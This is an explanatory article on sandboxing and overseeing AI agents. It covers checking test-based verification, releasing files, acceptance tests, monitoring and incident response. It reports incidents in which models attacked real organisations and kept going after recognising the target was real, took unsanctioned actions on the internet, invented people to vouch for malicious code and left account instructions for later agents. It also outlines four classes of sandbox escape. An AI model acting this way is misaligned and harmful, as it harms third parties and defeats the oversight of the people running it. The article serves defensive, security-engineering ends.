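Tests written by a model have limits too. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a method used such tests to choose among up to 500 attempts at each task. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, about 80% of tasks had at least one correct attempt, but the method picked a correct program for only 54.7% of all tasks. The best possible use of the test results would have reached 61.7%. Right and wrong programs often behaved identically on the tests, so the results could not be used to tell them apart.

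A person can add knowledge missing from both the agent and its tests, such as how the retailer records refunds. Reading every line of every result would take too long, so a person's time is best spent reviewing what the check compares, where its expected values come from, and which errors it would miss.

People can also review a sample of accepted results to estimate how many are wrong. If a reviewer finds 10 errors in 50 results, the true error rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to show that the check needs work. Results that move money or change a live system deserve individual review.

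| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests | Changes to the tests | Code written to fit the visible tests |
| Hidden tests, run in a new sandbox | Fitting code to known tests; tampering with the test software | Errors the tests don't cover |
| Permission to stop and report | Cheating when a task or test is faulty | Mistakes the agent doesn't notice |
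| Second model | Some visible errors and cheats | Convincing errors that fool both models |
| Human review | Misunderstandings of what the customer wanted | Errors in work nobody samples or reads closely |

### When files leave the sandbox

A correct result can still be dangerous to open. In July, the security company Pillar Security described ways in which four coding tools could affect the computer outside their sandboxes. In almost every case, as Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, explain, the agent didn't need to break the sandbox. It wrote a file it was allowed to write, and trusted software outside later ran or relied on that file. They group the weaknesses into four classes:

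- **Incomplete blocklists.** The sandbox permits everything except known dangers, and its designers overlooked one.
- **Settings that act as programs.** A code editor or build tool runs instructions from the project folder.
- **Commands judged by name.** A command on the approved list can do something harmful when it runs with different options.
- **Powerful background services.** The agent asks a program outside the sandbox to do what the sandbox forbids.

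Pillar Security sells a product that watches for such handovers, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. But several vendors fixed the flaws it reported, which supports the findings. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch two of the flaws, which it considered hard to exploit.

These tools ran on developers' own computers, where the agent and trusted software shared a project folder. With a hosted sandbox, the agent's files usually reach the customer's computer only when somebody downloads them or an automatic process collects them, so the customer has a chance to inspect them first.

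Schmid's example for Google's service downloads the whole environment as one archive and unpacks everything. The analyst needs only a chart and a report, but would also receive scripts, hidden settings and any files left by packages. Some of those files could also influence the next agent, as they could in a reused environment.

A safer release has seven steps:

1. **Name the expected files before the run.** For the analyst, these are `chart.png` and a plain-text report. Reject anything else unless someone can explain why the job needs it.
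2. **Copy them to a holding folder.** No editor, build tool or deployment system should watch this folder. If the files arrive in an archive, use software that refuses to write outside the folder.
3. **Remove active content.** Documents can contain macros, web pages can contain scripts, and spreadsheets can contain formulas. Convert them to simpler formats where possible.
4. **Repeat the check.** Run the customer's own tests in a new sandbox, as described above.
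5. **Review the changes.** Compare code with the last approved version. A person should approve every change to build scripts, editor settings, automatic jobs and agent instructions, even if the main program looks harmless.
6. **Build without deployment keys.** Building a program can run code from its project folder, so the build needs its own sandbox. Record a hash of the finished file.
7. **Release from a separate account.** Confirm that the hash matches the approved file, release it to a few users first, and keep the previous version ready. The agent should have no access to this account.

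Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether each file came from a person, a repository or an agent. Without that record, a reviewer may trust a settings file because it looks like a colleague wrote it.

The analyst's chart and text report need only the first four steps. If another program acts on the report automatically, for instance by ordering stock, the numbers can do harm even though the file contains no code. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices in a commentary for SC Media. The agent may read records and propose corrections, but it should need separate authorisation, enforced outside the model, to change a supplier's bank details or make a payment.

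## Testing the sandbox before use and watching it afterwards

The analyst sets network access to "disabled" before uploading the sales file, but that setting doesn't prove that the network is closed. In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its supposedly sealed test environments had been open for months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, models doing hacking exercises against fictional companies broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations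 Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

The connection was open, so no model had to break any isolation, and the models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. When the evidence suggested otherwise, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and carried on, Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. A customer therefore can't rely on the agent to notice that the isolation is missing.

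Unlike in ordinary use, the task in these runs was to break into computers, and Anthropic had left out the misuse filters and monitoring that accompany its public models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. An agent that draws sales charts has far less reason to attack anyone, but two companies can each assume that the other has closed the network whatever the job is. A customer that rents a sandbox from one company and a model from another faces much the same risk.

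Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so watching ordinary runs would have been a very slow way to find the open connection. A short script that tried to reach an outside website from the affected machines could have found it on the first attempt.

### A seven-step acceptance test

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes explicit limits for every place where an agent's code runs: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, controlled environment variables and no credentials unless somebody grants them. A customer can turn each limit into a test with a definite result.

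The test should use the same settings, image and account as the real job, but harmless data. A fixed script should run the test, because a model might skip a step or misreport an outcome. The script should start by fetching a page from a permitted site. If that fails, the network may be broken, and later failed connections would not show that the sandbox blocks forbidden sites.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
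|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact a server that the customer owns and hasn't listed, once through the proxy and once directly | Both attempts fail, and the server has no record of them | The allowlist is off or too broad, or programs can go around it |
| 2. Look up an unlisted name under a domain the customer owns | The lookup fails, and no query reaches the domain's DNS server | Code can leak data through name lookups |
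| 3. Contact the cloud provider's metadata address | No reply | Code may obtain the machine's own credentials |
| 4. Store a dummy key the way the real one will be stored, then search files, variables and running programs for it | At most a placeholder | Any program or package in the sandbox can take the real key |
| 5. Save a file, then look for it from a second session | The file isn't there | One job can read another's data or tamper with its scripts |
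| 6. Gradually exceed the limits on memory, disk space, processes and running time | The test program stops, and other jobs carry on normally | One faulty script can halt other work |
| 7. Delete the environment, then request it by its ID | An error, and no entry in the list of environments | Data and access outlive the job |

The direct attempt in step 1 matters because some filters work only if a program uses the proxy, and nothing forces it to. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a set of rules for scoring sandboxes, gives such filters 1 out of 4, however sophisticated the proxy is.

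In step 2, an error inside the sandbox doesn't show that the query was blocked. The query may already have reached the domain's own DNS server outside the sandbox, so the tester has to check that server's logs.

The metadata address in step 3 is an internal address where a cloud machine can fetch details about itself, often including temporary credentials for the account that runs it. Some services deliberately return a limited version of these details. If the address responds, the customer needs to find out what any credentials it returns can access.

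The search in step 4 should also cover the set-up stage. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns that a project's set-up commands run outside the sandbox, in an environment that contains the login token of whoever started the job. A colleague who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore run commands with that person's access. GitLab recommends requiring an owner's approval for changes to this file.

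For step 5, the tester should start the second session exactly as the next job will, including any environment ID that the job reuses.

A spending cap doesn't count as a pass in step 6. According to the AST rules, a billing quota won't stop a program from filling memory within a single session, and the real limit has to operate outside the sandbox, where the agent can't remove it. On a hosted platform, the customer should ask the provider before deliberately exceeding a limit.

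Agents that share a folder with other software, as on a developer's laptop, need two more tests to confirm that they can't write outside the project folder or change their own configuration files. NVIDIA's team considers both restrictions mandatory and doesn't want users to be able to approve exceptions for configuration files.

A pass shows only that the tested routes were closed on the day of the test. The test would miss an unknown kernel flaw, and finding one takes the kind of specialist work that SandboxEscapeBench tries to measure. In the SC Media commentary, Karliner advises teams to repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, tools, integrations or permissions change materially.

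### Sandboxes that fail open

A sandbox that passed every test may still be missing from a later job. GitLab runs its agents' jobs, which it calls flows, on machines called runners, and wraps each job in a sandboxing tool from Anthropic. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the job's image must contain this tool, and the job needs permission to create the namespaces the tool relies on. If either is missing, the job runs anyway, without a sandbox.

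A team can lose the network rules just by switching to a custom image that lacks the sandbox tool. The agent can then reach any site that its runner can reach. GitLab notes that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected." The only sign is a warning in the job's log, which few people read when the job succeeds.

GitLab chose to let its sandbox fail open so that flows keep running when the sandbox can't start. Google similarly lets an action proceed when a hook crashes.

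Since version 19.6, GitLab has had a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". If an administrator turns it on, the job fails instead of running without the sandbox, and individual projects can't override that choice. The sandbox had been generally available since version 18.8, so customers had no such setting for many releases.

Even this requirement has a gap, because GitLab checks for a command called `srt`, and a project that supplies its own image or set-up script decides which program has that name. GitLab acknowledges it can't guarantee isolation in such projects. It suggests restricting traffic where the jobs run, such as with a firewall on the runner, which works whether or not the sandbox has started.

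On any platform, a customer can guard against silent failure by running step 1 of the acceptance test at the start of every job and aborting if the unlisted server answers. Some jobs will stop for harmless reasons, such as a mistake in the test script, but for a quarterly report on real customers, a late result is much better than an exposed file. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure software deployments, also uses live probes to check its isolation.

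### How little twenty clean runs show

A boundary test can't predict what an agent will do with network access that the customer has left open on purpose. In the same month as Anthropic's review, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise with the network deliberately left open. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people.

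In the most serious sequence of events, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had provided internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against hacking. No agent broke out of its virtual machine. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that no permitted solution existed. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing, and thought the outcome was entirely predictable under those conditions.

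The rate of 10 in 122, or 8.2%, is therefore no estimate for an agent that writes sales reports. It is still a useful figure for working out how many trial runs a team needs. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 10/122 and *n* = 20, this is 0.18, so a team that made 20 trial runs would have an 18% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even though the agent misbehaves in about one run in twelve.

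The calculation also works in reverse. After 20 clean runs, the team can find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence by solving (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.14

Twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%. For larger numbers of clean runs, the highest failure rate not ruled out is about three divided by the number of runs.

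| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of this many clean runs if the true rate is 8.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 36 | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 1% | Practically none |

The average also combines widely different rates from the seven models AISI tested. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. A 20-run test would miss this behaviour less than 1% of the time at a 21% rate, but more than half the time at a 3% rate. A team should run its trials with the model it intends to use, and repeat them when it changes models.

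The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A customer's trials can be even less independent. Twenty reports from the same clean sales file show very little about how the agent would handle a file with an instruction hidden in a buyer's comment. Karliner suggests testing what happens when something blocks the task, when a tool fails, and when untrusted content tries to redirect the agent.

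This arithmetic doesn't apply to the acceptance test. A firewall rule normally produces the same result every time, so one passing run is enough until something changes.

Most teams won't make 300 trial runs for each new job, so they will usually start without knowing whether the rate is 1% or 10%. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and privileges. The retailer could start by having an agent write reports from old data with the names removed, and only much later give it a key to the live order database.

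### Logs, alerts and a way to stop

AISI's agents began taking unsanctioned actions on July 25, but AISI's security team did not learn of the problem until the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring alerted them to data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding a system that monitors evaluations as they run and can block actions outside their scope.

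A record of the model's tool calls isn't enough to monitor a sandbox, because one command can start a script that starts several other programs. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, also records the processes that each tool call starts, the files it reads or changes and the network connections it opens. A customer of a hosted platform may not be able to collect all of this, but can usually combine the session's transcript with whatever network records the provider supplies. Karliner's practical standard is that the logs should let somebody reconstruct what the agent attempted, what the controls allowed and what they blocked.

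The logs should be stored outside the sandbox, in an account the agent can't access, because code that can write to a log can usually falsify it. They may also contain rows from the sales file, so the customer should set a date for deleting them.

Somebody also has to decide which events deserve attention. For the analyst's report, with the network closed, the limits might be:

| Event | Example limit | Response |
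|---|---|---|
| Refused connections | Five in one run | Alert the person on duty |
| A successful connection to any outside site | One | Block all traffic and stop the run |
| An attempt to use a credential the job doesn't need | One | Stop the run and check the credential's recent use |
| Spending | $6.50, twice Google's upper estimate for this kind of job | Pause the run |
| Running time | One hour | Stop the run |

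A single refused connection is weak evidence of a security problem, because an agent that tries to install a missing package will cause one. If every refusal raised an alert, staff would soon learn to ignore alerts.

The stop control must work without the model's cooperation. Since an interrupt can be slow while a command is running, the customer also needs a way to cut the connection. A sensible incident procedure runs in this order:

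1. **Block outgoing traffic** at the proxy or firewall.
2. **Revoke the credentials** at the services that issued them.
3. **Stop the run**, its schedule and every other job with the same settings. AISI stopped all related evaluations, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began.
4. **Save the evidence**: the logs, the transcript and a copy of the sandbox's disk. Deleting the sandbox first would destroy some of it.
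5. **Search earlier runs** for the same behaviour. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and found incidents that were up to three months old.
6. **Tell the people affected.** Anthropic notified the three organisations four days after starting its review. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.
7. **Fix the cause and repeat the acceptance test** before starting again with less access.

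The procedure needs a named person who answers the alerts, including at night if the agent works at night. It also needs practice. Karliner advises teams to confirm that they can revoke credentials and shut down workloads. The acceptance test can serve as a drill, because its forbidden connections should set off the alerts and the team can time the response.

AISI ran a larger exercise of this kind, using AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. The agents helped it find misconfigurations, and its more advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials. The methods that took more human effort gave more useful results.

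### Scoring schemes

Customers can't fully test every sandbox they are considering. A published score would save them time, but well-known security frameworks don't supply one. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, reviews several of these frameworks. It finds catalogues of threats, rules for managing risk and a scale for model theft, but no way to grade an individual sandbox.

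The closest match is the taxonomy whose rules appeared in the acceptance test. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which introduces it, divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength (how hard the protection is to bypass) and from 0 to 3 for how finely the customer can adjust it. For example, a Firecracker microVM gets 4 for isolation, and a secret in an ordinary environment variable gets 1 for credentials.

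E2B, which rents out Firecracker sandboxes, scores 4 for files, 2 for network and 1 for credentials. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if all three scores are at least 2, so E2B fails despite its strong isolation. The author proposes combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. Adding a tool called Warden raises the credentials score to 2, so the combination passes.

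The sales file could still leave the sandbox, because a network score of 2 means only that programs inside can't get around the filter. The score doesn't depend on which sites the customer has listed, so an allowlist containing `*` would get the same strength score as one with a single entry. Taking the higher score also assumes that the added tool handles all of the sandbox's traffic and credentials, which the customer would have to test.

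Most of the 26 published scorecards are based on documentation rather than tests, which makes their scores preliminary under the AST rules. Amazon once advertised "complete isolation" for a sandbox that still allowed public name lookups, and someone scoring it from that description would probably have given its network the full 4 points. TechRadar adds that the taxonomy doesn't cover what happens after containment fails, or how quickly an alert reaches a person. In AISI's case, the days after containment failed were the ones that mattered.

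Two other schemes put more weight on evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates a particular release of an agent by maturity level. An agent that runs code without isolation or leaves its secrets unprotected can't rise above an early level, however good the rest of it is. Assessors can also test the release against synthetic systems and attacks that are new to it, and lower its rating if the results don't support it.

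In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) rate the evidence for a specific claim on fifteen dimensions. The claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If the claim is that buyers' names can't leave the sandbox, excellent evidence about the kernel wouldn't make up for untested DNS lookups.

| Scheme | What it rates | How it combines ratings | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
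| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | A product's protection in seven layers | Takes the highest score in each layer when products work together | Mostly relies on documents; leaves out the customer's own settings |
| *AgentStripes* | One release of an agent | Missing basics hold the whole agent at a low level | Rates the whole agent, so it gives little detail about the sandbox |
| Singh and colleagues | The evidence for one claim | The weakest necessary evidence sets the limit | Somebody must decide which evidence the claim needs |

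The taxonomy is good enough for the retailer to draw up a shortlist, since the retailer can ask the vendor about a low score for network or credentials. Singh and colleagues' rule is better for the final decision, because the retailer has one particular file to protect and can run the acceptance test on the one or two remaining products.
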